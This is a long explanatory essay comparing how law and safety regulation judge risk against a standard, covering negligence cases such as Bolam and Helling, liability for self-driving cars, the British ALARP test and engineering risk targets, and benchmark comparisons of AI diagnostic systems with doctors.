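The usual reply is that a slightly less effective drug may be better in other ways. GAO mentions improved safety, fewer interactions with other drugs, convenience and lower cost. A more convenient drug can even save more lives overall. Suppose the standard heart drug prevents 2.5 deaths per 100 patients who receive it, but it requires an infusion in hospital and a quarter of patients never get it in time. It then prevents about 1.9 deaths per 100 patients overall. A pill that prevents 0.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients who receive it, but reaches everyone, prevents 2.1.

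This reply is strong when the advantage is real and goes to the person who takes the risk. A patient can reasonably accept a slightly higher chance of relapse to avoid severe nausea, provided someone explains the choice. The reply is weaker when the advantage is a lower price, because the insurer may keep the savings while the patient bears the risk, although a public health service could spend the money on other patients. It fails for a drug with no advantage. FDA can still approve such a drug, because the law requires it to be effective but doesn't require it to be as good as its rivals.

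In breast screening, the main advantage of AI is that it saves radiologists time. An earlier analysis of MASAI found that AI reduced their screen-reading workload by 44%, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). In a news release quoted by AJMC (2026), Gommers said this could free radiologists for other work and might shorten waiting times. The women screened bear the risk of a missed cancer, and only some of them would benefit from shorter waits. But the best estimate is that AI reduced this risk, so a possible loss is much easier to justify here than for a drug that is probably a little worse.

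## How does the law judge a single decision against a standard of care?

In a negligence case, a court usually looks at one decision about one patient, whereas a clinical trial measures a treatment's results across thousands of patients. The court asks whether the doctor took the care that the law expects in those circumstances. This is the standard of care, and a doctor's good overall record is not enough to meet it.

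A surgeon whose patients have half as many complications as her colleagues' patients beats the statistical baseline, but she is still negligent if she operates on the wrong knee. Another surgeon meets the standard of care every time, in that reviewers can find no operation in which he did anything a competent surgeon would not have done. His hospital still has good reason to worry about him if his patients have twice the usual number of complications.

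Machines can produce the same split. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90% but cause all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs. They note that courts do not offset one death against others that the defendant prevented. They also imagine a robotaxi fleet that gets rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars. The driver behind takes the blame each time, so no single crash counts against the robotaxis, although the risk has doubled.

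### Who decides what counts as careful?

English law judges a professional's decision largely by the profession's own standards. The leading case concerned John Bolam, a psychiatric patient who suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy in 1954. His doctor had not restrained him, and doctors disagreed about whether restraints prevented fractures or caused them. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", according to MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*. The jury found for the hospital. Courts now use this standard, known as the Bolam test, for professional negligence in all fields, according to isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*.

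The responsible body can be a minority. *Bolam, Bolitho and Informed Consent* (Ruck Keene, 2023) quotes a recent ruling that there is no negligence even if a large majority of practitioners would have acted differently, as long as the minority's approach is rational. Courts also judge a decision without hindsight. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, the House of Lords held that an operation that turned out to be unnecessary was not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the decision when the surgeon made it.

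The House of Lords added a limit in 1997. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties and had two frightening episodes. Nurses called the doctor both times, but she did not come. After a third episode his heart stopped, and he suffered severe brain damage. The health authority admitted that the doctor should have come or sent someone, so the dispute was over whether proper care would have included putting a tube into his airway. Five experts said any competent doctor would have done it, and three said it would not have been appropriate.

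The trial judge saw the force of the argument for the tube, but he thought he had no right to replace the experts' views with his own. The House of Lords upheld his decision. It said a judge may reject expert opinion only if that opinion "cannot be logically supported at all". The three experts had a defensible reason, since the procedure meant anaesthetising and ventilating a small child.

In an earlier case, *Hucks v Cole*, a doctor knew that his patient's skin infection could lead to blood poisoning but did not give her penicillin. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same. The court still found him negligent, because the danger was grave, the precaution was cheap and easy, and nobody could give a good reason for omitting it.

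Fordham (1998) argues in *The Bolam Test Lives On* that the limit is much too weak, because a judge can find a doctor negligent only by declaring that eminent experts hold a view no logic can support, which few judges will do. In other trials, the judge just decides which witnesses are more convincing. The UK Supreme Court has done little to address this criticism. Ruck Keene reports that in 2023 it again said judges would reject expert opinion on this ground only in "a rare case". The court did confirm one important exception, that doctors must tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and its reasonable alternatives, whatever other doctors usually disclose.

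### When a whole profession is careless

American courts have been more willing to overrule common practice. In March 1928, a gale sank two coal barges, each towed by a different tug. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning, but the tugs' only radios belonged to the captains and were not working. Four other tows had taken shelter after at least some of their captains heard an earlier, milder forecast. The tugs' owner argued that most companies did not supply radios. In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must have the last word.

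Lawyers often quote that line, but it goes further than the case required. Hand also noted that the industry had no settled custom about radios. One company supplied them and others relied on their crews to bring them, so he only had to decide that the more careful company was right.

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington found a whole profession's custom negligent. Barbara Helling had seen the same eye doctors since 1959, mostly about her contact lenses. They first tested her for glaucoma in 1968, when she was 32 and had already lost most of her field of vision. Experts for both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease, compared with 2 to 3% of older people. The court held the doctors negligent anyway because the pressure test was simple, harmless and fairly cheap.

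The decision is less obviously right than it looks. The judges had in front of them the one patient in 25,000 who needed the test, but a policy of testing affects the other 24,999 too. Suppose that the test costs $10 and gives a false alarm for 1 healthy patient in 100 (both figures are invented):

| | Under 40 | Over 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested to find one case | 25,000 | 40 |
| Cost of finding one case | $250,000 | $400 |
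| False alarms for each case found | about 250 | fewer than one |

Testing the young might still be worthwhile, because glaucoma can blind people for life. But the court did not do this calculation, and could not have done it from Helling's case alone. Three of the nine judges agreed with the result but not the reasoning. They found it illogical to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed, and thought the court was really imposing something close to strict liability, which makes someone pay even without fault.

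Washington's legislators tried to undo *Helling*. Their original bill would have held doctors to the skill "practiced" by others in the profession, but the final version said "possessed". In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the Supreme Court of Washington decided that this word left *Helling* intact, because eye doctors possess the skill to do a simple test even if they don't usually do it. Two judges dissented on this point, arguing that the legislature had plainly meant to restore the profession's own standard.

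### A middle way for medicine

The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence courts, has taken a position between these extremes. Its members approved a restatement of medical malpractice law on 17 May 2024 (American Law Institute, *Torts*, 2024). Under Section 5, doctors must use the level of skill and care that is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in comparable conditions.

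The standard is therefore what doctors consider competent, which can differ from what they do. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) gives an example. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar reduces the complications of diabetes, only a quarter of diabetic patients were getting the recommended number of tests each year. A doctor who skipped the tests was following common practice, but other doctors could still testify that this was not competent care. Jurors cannot invent a medical standard, as the judges in *Helling* arguably did.

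Peters, who advised the drafters, describes a dispute over how much weight to give customary practice. An early draft treated it as presumptively correct. The drafters removed that presumption after objections, mainly from lawyers on the patients' side, but they still state in their comments that prevailing practice is usually competent.

A restatement does not bind a court until judges adopt it, and Kaye and Appelbaum (2025) noted in *Medical Malpractice* that the new standard was not yet law. But the change may be modest in practice. Peters reports that by 2000 about 40% of states were already judging doctors by reasonable care instead of custom.

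### Judging a self-driving car one crash at a time

Koopman and Widen's *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* proposes judging self-driving cars in a similar way. The law would treat the software as a "computer driver". If it failed to "imitate or exceed" the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances, a court would find it negligent and the manufacturer would pay.

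If a robotaxi runs a red light and hits someone on a crossing, and the law treats its software as the driver, the victim only has to show what the car did. Under product liability, the victim might need expensive experts to find a defect in the software. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. Widen and Koopman (2023) explain in *Winning the Imitation Game* that calling the software a driver therefore also serves a constitutional purpose, because it keeps questions of liability with the states.

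In April 2026, a Missouri Senate committee was considering a similar approach, in bills that would subject automated vehicles to liability for negligent operation as well as for product defects. The Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) called the change premature.

The proposal could be demanding if courts look at the whole drive. In the Santa Monica collision, for instance, a court would have to consider both how quickly an attentive driver would have braked and whether that driver would have approached the school more slowly.

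### Machines fail in strange ways

Machines make mistakes that people never make, so a human may seem a poor comparator. One example is from San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath. Koopman argues in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that any reasonable human driver would have remembered running someone over and stayed put.

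The human comparison works very well here, because the stranger the mistake, the more certain it is that an attentive person would have avoided it. It works less well where a machine could have done better than any person. Koopman says the robotaxi could have stopped before it touched the pedestrian, but only by reacting faster than an alert human. If the law requires only human care, that failure to brake was not negligent, even if a better-designed car would have saved her from injury.

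Another difficulty is that one fault can affect a whole fleet. Koopman and Widen mention faulty software updates and power cuts that disable traffic lights. A court could find negligence in each resulting crash, but the careless act may have been an engineer's decision to release the update without enough testing. A competent engineer is a better comparator for that decision than a driver. Marchant (2025) argues in *Swords and Shields* that courts should look to the industry's private safety standards, treating compliance as a partial defence and non-compliance as evidence of carelessness. The defence should be only partial because companies that help to write a standard can lag behind together, as tug owners did.

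Koopman also imagines robotaxis that reduce America's road deaths from 40,000 a year to 40, but each of the 40 is a horrific death that no human driver would have caused. A court that judged each crash separately would find negligence in all of them. That would be a good reason to compensate the families, but not to ban the cars. Awards of $10 million per death would total $400 million a year, or about a hundredth of a cent for each mile Americans drive. Liability of that size would not keep the cars off the road, but public anger might.

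### What is a reasonable machine?

A deeper objection is that nobody has settled what "reasonable" means for a machine. Legal scholars have proposed definitions that have little in common with Koopman and Widen's. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes judging AI agents that carry out tasks for a user by how they are designed. Developers would have to build in certain checks, which might stop the agent before it makes a large financial commitment or does something irreversible. An auditor can verify that these checks exist, but an agent that has them all can still behave foolishly between checks.

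Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, would use injury rates. An AI system would be negligent if it caused injuries more often than all humans and AI systems doing the same activity, taken together. Suppose human drivers injure 4 people per million miles and the leading robotaxis injure 1:

```
Robotaxis drive 10% of miles:   0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7
Robotaxis drive 50% of miles:   0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5
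Robotaxis drive 90% of miles:   0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3
```

A small competitor that injures 2 people per million miles would pass at first, but it would become negligent once the leading robotaxis drove more than two-thirds of all miles, even though its cars had not changed and were still twice as safe as human drivers. This gives weaker companies a strong reason to improve. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that courts would not have to investigate how an AI system works internally. But Diamantis's rule is a statistical baseline, even though it is called negligence. If a robotaxi from a safe fleet ran a red light and hit you, you would lose your negligence claim because the fleet injures few people per mile.

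The objection is right that the word has no settled meaning, but that is also true when it is applied to people. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò et al., 2025) notes that researchers have tried to define good driving for over a century without agreeing on a single framework. Peters reports that doctors reviewing malpractice cases typically disagree with each other in 25 to 30% of them. Courts manage because they only have to decide the case before them, and many cases are clear, as when a driver runs a red light. Engineers have a harder job because they must decide how the car will behave before anyone knows which situations will end up in court.

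### Should robotaxis meet a professional standard?

Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) considers whether to hold robotaxis to the standard of people who drive for a living, since an attentive, unimpaired driver may still be an amateur. Robotaxis carry paying passengers, and we judge a bus driver who hits a child near a school more severely than an ordinary motorist because we expect a professional to anticipate the danger.

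The newsletter is sympathetic to this standard but acknowledges several serious objections. One is that professional drivers have no precise rule for how much to slow down near parked cars, so a court could always decide after a crash that the machine should have been more careful. Another is that companies' explanations of past crashes would become rules, and companies would limit robotaxis to wide, empty streets to avoid blame. A higher standard could also cause deaths by delaying cars that are already safer than average drivers.

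The last objection is strong against making the professional standard a condition for a licence, but much weaker against using it to decide who pays after a crash, because the cars can keep driving. To deal with hindsight, Changing Lanes proposes fixed rules for places where the danger is obvious in advance, such as roadworks and school zones during school hours. Elsewhere, companies would disclose what the car perceived and how it responded, and regulators would commit to not treating every bad outcome as proof of fault.

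A professional standard could be lenient, depending on who counts as the profession. If the profession is bus and taxi drivers, the standard is higher than ordinary care. But only a few companies build self-driving cars, and if they are the profession, two or three of them could claim under the Bolam test to be a responsible body of opinion that approves of what they all do.

### When AI raises the standard for people

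AI may change what a careful doctor or other professional has to do, as radios did for tug owners. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that using a tool becomes a duty once it outperforms people at a reasonable cost. This has partly happened already in finance, where Australian authorities took action against the bank Westpac and the casino company Crown for not having adequate automated systems. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the tugboat reasoning to AI developers, who would have to act on the warnings in their own safety logs and risk assessments.

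How soon the duty arises depends on which rule a court follows. Suppose an inexpensive AI tool clearly helps radiologists find dangerous tumours, and a third of them use it. A radiologist who doesn't use it misses a tumour that it would have flagged.

| Rule | What the court has to decide | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Bolam and Bolitho | Whether a responsible body of radiologists still works without the tool and has a logical reason | Probably not negligent |
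| American Law Institute | Whether radiologists regard working without it as competent | Depends on the experts |
| *The T.J. Hooper* and *Helling* | Whether prudence requires the tool, whatever the profession does | Quite possibly negligent |

Real evidence is often less clear. In the Swedish breast screening trial, AI helped radiologists detect a larger share of cancers, but the trial did not show that AI reduced the number diagnosed between screenings. A court that required the tool on that basis would risk repeating the mistake in *Helling*, where judges set a policy for everyone after looking at one patient whom a test would have helped.

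A duty to use a tool is also different from a duty to follow its advice. Suppose an AI system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor in 80. Both are right in 75 cases, only the AI in 15, only the doctor in 5, and neither in 5. When only one of them is right, it is the AI three times out of four. A doctor who overrules the system on a hunch will usually be wrong, but a doctor who has information the system lacks, such as a symptom missing from the records, may be reasonable to overrule it. A court would have to look at the reason for overruling the system as well as the result.

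If using AI becomes part of competent practice, a new AI system that works alone would have to match a radiologist who uses AI instead of one who doesn't. That is a higher standard if the radiologist catches some of the tool's mistakes. If radiologists simply accept the tool's output, the comparison is mostly between two AI systems.

Drivers could face a similar change. Today a tired person who drives home carefully and still causes a crash can argue that they had no other way to get home. If a cheap and much safer robotaxi had been two minutes away, a court might decide that choosing to drive was careless.

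## When is a risk as low as reasonably practicable?

A careful driver might be negligent for driving when a safer robotaxi was two minutes away. By similar reasoning, British safety law requires anyone who runs a factory, pipeline or railway to reduce each risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A good accident record is no defence if they skipped a precaution they could reasonably have taken.

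### A death in a coal mine

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about the death of Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery. He was walking along an underground road when part of the side wall fell and killed him. The wall was hard clay with no timber or lining to support it, and contained a slippery fossilised tree. By law the mine's owner had to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner's only defence was to prove that doing so had not been reasonably practicable.

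The Court of Appeal explained that deciding what is "reasonably practicable" means weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk, and the greater the risk, the less weight they should have. *Gross Disproportion, Step by Step* (Goose, 2006) quotes a further condition, that the owner must do this weighing before the accident.

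This test is stricter than ordinary negligence. The owner must pay for some precautions that cost more than they are worth, and also has the burden of proof, as a drug company does in a non-inferiority trial. If nobody knows how often walls collapse or what supports would cost, the owner has no defence.

### Three bands of risk

The workplace regulator HSE sorts risks into three bands, using a framework it first published for nuclear power in February 1988. HSE gives these guidelines for a person's risk of death in a year:

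| Band | Workers | Public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must become safer or stop, except in special circumstances |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | The activity may continue if its risk is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more |

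A 1 in a million chance of dying each year is very small compared with the risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. Even in the lowest risk band, the law requires any precaution that is reasonably practicable.

Large accidents have a separate limit. HSE considers it intolerable for a major industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 people or more. Suppose a chemical plant stands next to a village of 500 people and has a 1 in 4,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 50 of them. Each villager's risk is 1 in 40,000 per year, well within the tolerable band, but the plant exceeds the limit for large accidents. HSE based that limit on a political judgment about the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers had considered just tolerable after improvements.

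A risk can also be low on average but much higher for some people. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the British public a year, which is in the lowest band. HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants were in more danger than average.

### Must the employer spend £2 million?

Suppose 50 workers each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year. A new ventilation system would cost £2 million and halve the risk for 20 years. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* currently puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000.

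```
Deaths expected without it:    50 × 1/1,000 × 20 = 1
Deaths prevented:              1 × 1/2 = 0.5
Value of preventing them:      0.5 × £2,264,000 = £1,132,000
Cost divided by benefit:       £2,000,000 / £1,132,000 ≈ 1.8
```

The system would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because it costs more than its benefit is worth. Under ALARP, whether it is required depends on the disproportion factor, which is the highest ratio of cost to benefit that does not count as grossly disproportionate. HSE's nuclear specialists start from a factor of up to 3 for workers. For the public, they start from 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.

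| Disproportion factor | Most the employer must spend | Must it pay £2 million? | Must it pay £4 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit) | £1.1 million | No | No |
| 2 | £2.3 million | Yes | No |
| 3 | £3.4 million | Yes | No |
| 10 | £11.3 million | Yes | Yes |

The employer must buy the system at a factor of 2 or more. If it cost £4 million, the employer would have to buy it at a factor of 10 but not at 3. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for hazardous industries that HSE has since withdrawn, called for a factor of at least 10 at the edge of the unacceptable band, where these workers' risk lies. The Court of Appeal's remark about great risks also favours a high factor.

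The result also depends on the discount rate and on which costs and benefits are included. The sum above values a death prevented in 20 years the same as one prevented today. HSE's guidance effectively discounts future safety benefits by 1.5% a year, which would reduce the benefit to about £970,000. The employer would then not have to buy the £2 million system at a factor of 2, but still would at 3. (The Treasury revised its discount rates in October 2026, according to Coverdale's *HM Treasury Green Book Cost-Benefit Analysis Primitives* (2026), a software manual.) A full analysis would also count the injuries that the system prevents and subtract any savings from its cost, both of which favour buying it.

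### Why most employers never do this sum

Most employers can instead rely on recognised good practice, which includes official codes, published technical standards and guidance agreed by an industry. The people who wrote these have already weighed the cost against the risk, at least in principle.

An employer can't use a cost-benefit calculation to justify doing less than good practice requires. HSE expects the same controls however short the exposure. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be there even if someone uses the machine for five minutes a year, although a calculation for those five minutes would probably show that the guard isn't worth the money.

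HSE also warns its inspectors against asking for too much. A precaution does not become good practice just because a few employers have adopted it, and an employer that has gone beyond the accepted standard may return to that standard. Old plants don't always have to meet modern standards, since adding a safety feature to an existing building can cost far more than including it in the original design.

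By the same logic, HSE is much stricter about new houses near chemical plants than about existing ones, because refusing planning permission is cheap compared with making an existing plant safer. HSE advises against most significant housing developments where the risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the limit for the public.

Where good practice is missing or out of date, employers have to consider what else they could do, but even then they may not need a numerical analysis. Pinner Fair in London, for example, attracts about 50,000 people to a few narrow streets. HSE studied it in 1993. Without having to put a monetary value on visitors' lives, it ranked the dangers from very low to very high and found that simple changes to the layout and organisation would remove some of them.

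### How a very safe system can fail

Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year in a city, and the robotaxis that replace them kill 10. The company learns that a better way of cleaning the cars' sensors would cost £1 million a year and prevent one of the ten deaths, but decides against it.

The fleet easily has a positive risk balance, with or without clean sensors. But its risk is not ALARP, because the company turned down a precaution that costs less than half of what it is worth, and the 90 lives saved don't offset that.

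A risk can also be ALARP when the work is very dangerous. Workers at a demolition firm face a 1 in 2,000 risk of death each year, far above the average for British construction. Their risk is ALARP because the firm follows good practice and the cheapest remaining precaution would cost £50 million per death prevented, 22 times the official value of preventing a death.

ALARP therefore gives companies a reason to keep improving after their vehicles become safer than human drivers, which a comparison with human drivers does not. But a company can fail the ALARP test only over a precaution that someone has thought of, so a company that never studies its sensors may look better than one that does. Under HSE's withdrawn guidance, risks were ALARP if neither the operator nor the inspectors could identify a further measure that seemed reasonable, so the verdict depended on how hard they looked. Comparing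 a fleet's deaths per mile with the rate for human drivers avoids this weakness, because it would reveal a dangerous fleet even if nobody knew how to fix it.

### Rules that tell engineers when to stop

Other engineering rules set a level of safety that is enough, whatever further improvements would cost.

The French rule GAMAB ("at least as good overall") lets engineers accept a higher risk in one place if they reduce risk elsewhere. A metro line could have more accidents at platform edges if it had fewer collisions. GAMAB also prevents the gradual decline that non-inferiority margins can allow in medicine. Each new system becomes the baseline for the next, and the rule allows no margin for being worse, so safety should not fall as long as engineers can measure it accurately.

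Minimum endogenous mortality, a German rule, starts from the age group least likely to die, which is children between about 5 and 15. The railway standard that describes the rule puts their death rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. It assumes that a person may be exposed to about 20 technical systems, and so allows each one to add a twentieth of that rate:

```
2/10,000 × 1/20 = 1/100,000 per person per year
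```

Children in rich countries now die less often than this, so a limit recalculated today would be stricter.

Under EU Regulation 402/2013, a company that makes a significant change to a railway can show that each risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the change with a similar system already in use, or estimating the risk directly. For direct estimates, the EU has added numerical targets for technical failures. A failure that could lead directly to an accident with many deaths should happen no more than once in a billion operating hours. An engineer who shows that the target is met does not have to reduce the risk further, even if a cheap improvement is available that ALARP would require.

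Aviation regulators use the same number for any failure that would probably destroy a large passenger aircraft. They derived it from past accidents. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures:

```
1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour
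```

So this apparently absolute limit is really a comparison with older aircraft, divided among the parts of a new one.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of components. If each of two independent control systems fails in one hour out of 100,000, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. This calculation is wrong if the systems share a power supply or a software bug, so engineers work hard to show that failures are independent.

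| Rule | When can the engineer stop? |
|---|---|
| ALARP | When every remaining precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth |
| GAMAB | When the new system is at least as safe overall as the old one |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | When the system adds no more than 1 death per 100,000 people a year |
| EU rail rules | When a code of practice, a similar system or a risk estimate shows that the risk is acceptable |
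| Aviation | When each catastrophic failure is rarer than about once in a billion flight hours |

### Putting a price on life

HSE values preventing a death at about £2.3 million. Many people object to setting a price on a worker's life, but HSE says the figure is not what society or a court would pay for a real person. Nobody would leave a trapped miner underground because rescuing him cost more than that. The figure is based largely on what people would pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay £17 for a precaution that should prevent one death among them, the group values preventing that death at £1.7 million, which is about the part of HSE's figure that covers human costs. The rest is mainly lost output and other financial costs.

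Refusing to name a figure doesn't avoid the problem either, because an employer that rejects the £2 million ventilation system has still decided that £4 million per death prevented is too much. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* argues that using explicit values makes government decisions more consistent and transparent, and would lead to more spending on safety in some areas.

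This is a good reply to people who think we can avoid such trade-offs. It is less convincing on fairness, since the employer keeps the £2 million and the workers bear the risk. The disproportion factor and the upper limit on individual risk give workers some protection but don't give them a say in the decision.

### When nobody knows the probability

The calculation also needs probabilities that may be little better than guesses. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views published by Britain's pipeline operators, gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 240. Over the plant's 25-year life, the expected harm is valued at £8,200 at the values then in use, so with a factor of 10 the company might have to spend up to £82,000 to eliminate the risk.

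HSE's withdrawn guidance says that estimates of how often accidents happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the real chance is 1 in 10,000, the ceiling rises to £820,000. A company that doesn't want to spend the money has a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

To guard against this, the company should show how the result changes under different assumptions, and a narrow result in its favour is not enough when the inputs are very uncertain. The company should adopt a precaution if there is good reason to think that serious harm is possible and the uncertainty is too great to rule the precaution out by calculation. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) also advises that a lack of certainty is not a sufficient reason for doing nothing. These rules work well for precautions of moderate cost but are harder to apply to very expensive ones, because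 someone still has to decide how likely the harm must be to justify the money.

### How much discretion does the operator have?

No formula defines "gross", so two companies could look at the same risk and reach different answers. In a review published in March 2025, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates Britain's railways, found "a lack of consistency" in how the industry tests what is reasonably practicable. ORR's *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2026) reports that the industry has since improved its guidance, analytical tools and training.

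Goose, a chemical engineer at HSE, tried to reduce this discretion with a formula for the disproportion factor:

```
Factor = 3 + (how bad × how risky × how variable)

How bad:        log₁₀(average deaths per accident)
How risky:      log₁₀(100,000 × expected deaths per year)
How variable:   log₁₀(deaths in worst accident / average deaths)

Any term below 1 counts as 1.
```

One chlorine plant in Goose's paper had accidents that would kill 2.5 people on average, but the worst could kill 4,515. The plant was expected to cause one death about every 150 years. The three terms are 1, 2.8 and 3.3, so the factor is about 12. With a slightly different scaling that Goose also considered, the factor is 19. He did not claim that any version was scientifically true. A formula would make companies more consistent, but whoever chose the scaling would still be making a value judgement.

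The freedom also has advantages, because an operator usually knows its plant better than the regulator does and may find a cheaper way to make it safe. The arrangement depends on inspectors having the time and expertise to challenge a bad calculation.

### Could ALARP work for AI?

ALARP is attractive for general-purpose AI because it doesn't need a human comparator. A regulator can ask instead whether the developer has left out a cheap precaution.

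The developer may not need to know the risk precisely either. Suppose an automatic check on drug doses costs £1 million a year to run. With a factor of 3, the developer must add the check if it prevents at least one death every seven years or so. That may be fairly easy to judge for a chatbot that millions of people ask about medicines, even if nobody can say how many deaths the chatbot causes in total.

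The test is much harder to apply to catastrophic risks. Suppose a safeguard costs £100 million and might prevent an AI-caused disaster that kills a million people. One expert thinks it lowers the probability by 1 in 1,000, and another thinks by 1 in 10 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £23 billion by the first expert's estimate and up to £2.3 million by the second's. The calculation can't settle whether the safeguard is required, because the experts disagree entirely about one of its inputs, the reduction in probability.

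HSE's precautionary approach would favour adopting the safeguard, provided there is evidence or a plausible explanation of how the disaster could happen. But the same argument would support almost any other safeguard against a disaster of that size, including some that don't work. A regulator would need evidence that each safeguard reduces the risk, and would probably have to rank them by how much protection they offer for the money.

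Good practice would help less than it does in a factory, because the technology changes quickly and there is little experience to draw on. If one AI developer introduced an expensive safeguard, its rivals could cite HSE's warning about precautions that only a few employers have adopted, and say that the safeguard was not yet good practice. They would still have to show that its cost was grossly disproportionate, but they would be relying on the same uncertain probabilities.

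HSE's framework offers one way to act without estimating the probability of disaster. HSE will consider banning an activity if the risk is so high and so hard to control that nobody is confident any measure would work. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer, in 1967 partly because it was so difficult to keep workers from being exposed. Under this approach, the developer of a powerful AI system would have to show that its controls work, which it can at least partly test. But manufacturers had alternatives to 2-naphthylamine, so people gave up relatively little when it was banned. Banning a powerful AI system could mean giving up medical advances that would save many lives, and HSE's framework normally disregards such benefits once it places a risk in the unacceptable band.

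## What are general-purpose AI systems compared with today?

ALARP would let a regulator judge an AI developer without comparing its system with people or with other products. In practice, most of the evidence about general-purpose AI involves a comparison, and four kinds are common:

| Comparator | Outcome | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, such as doctors | Correct diagnoses, or potentially harmful advice | None |
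| People without the AI | Difficult tasks completed | None |
| What is already available, including rival AI systems | Added risk of a catastrophe | A word such as "meaningful" |
| Thresholds set by the developer | Dangerous capabilities | Chosen by the developer |

### Are the systems better than doctors?

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published in *Science* a test of MAI-DxO, a system that uses language models to diagnose patients step by step. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a simulated panel of experts decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its ideas as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports that on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis 83% of the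 time and doctors 36%, and that on more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

The size of the system's lead depends on which doctors we compare it with. Doctors who could consult textbooks and online references scored 36%, while those who couldn't scored 22%, so access to references cut the system's lead from 61 percentage points to 47. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), tested 21 generalists without references. They averaged 20%, but the best scored 41%, so comparing the system with the best doctor would have doubled the baseline.

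A family doctor would also refer many of these patients to a specialist, which the test did not allow. Nori and colleagues ask whether an AI system with such broad and deep knowledge should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. The *Science* study did not include specialist teams either.

The patients were simulated too. A language model with access to the case file answered questions about the patient. If someone ordered a test whose result was not in the file, the model made up a realistic one, as Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench*, the project's website.

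A bigger problem is that every patient in the journal cases was ill, so nobody could measure false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about headaches and 10 of them have something dangerous (the figures are invented):

| | Dangerous cases found | Other patients sent for risky tests |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 9 of 10 | 198 of 990 |
| Doctor | 7 of 10 | 50 of 990 |

The AI system would lead by 90% to 70% on a benchmark of the 10 dangerous cases. But whether patients would be better off with it depends on how much harm the 148 extra tests cause.

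Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston came closer to ordinary practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that they included past cases from the hospital's emergency department. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). That 12-point lead is much smaller than Microsoft's, though the studies used different systems and cases.

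Neither study can show whether patients do better, because the AI's answers did not affect anyone's treatment. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' assessments.

### Counting harm instead of right answers

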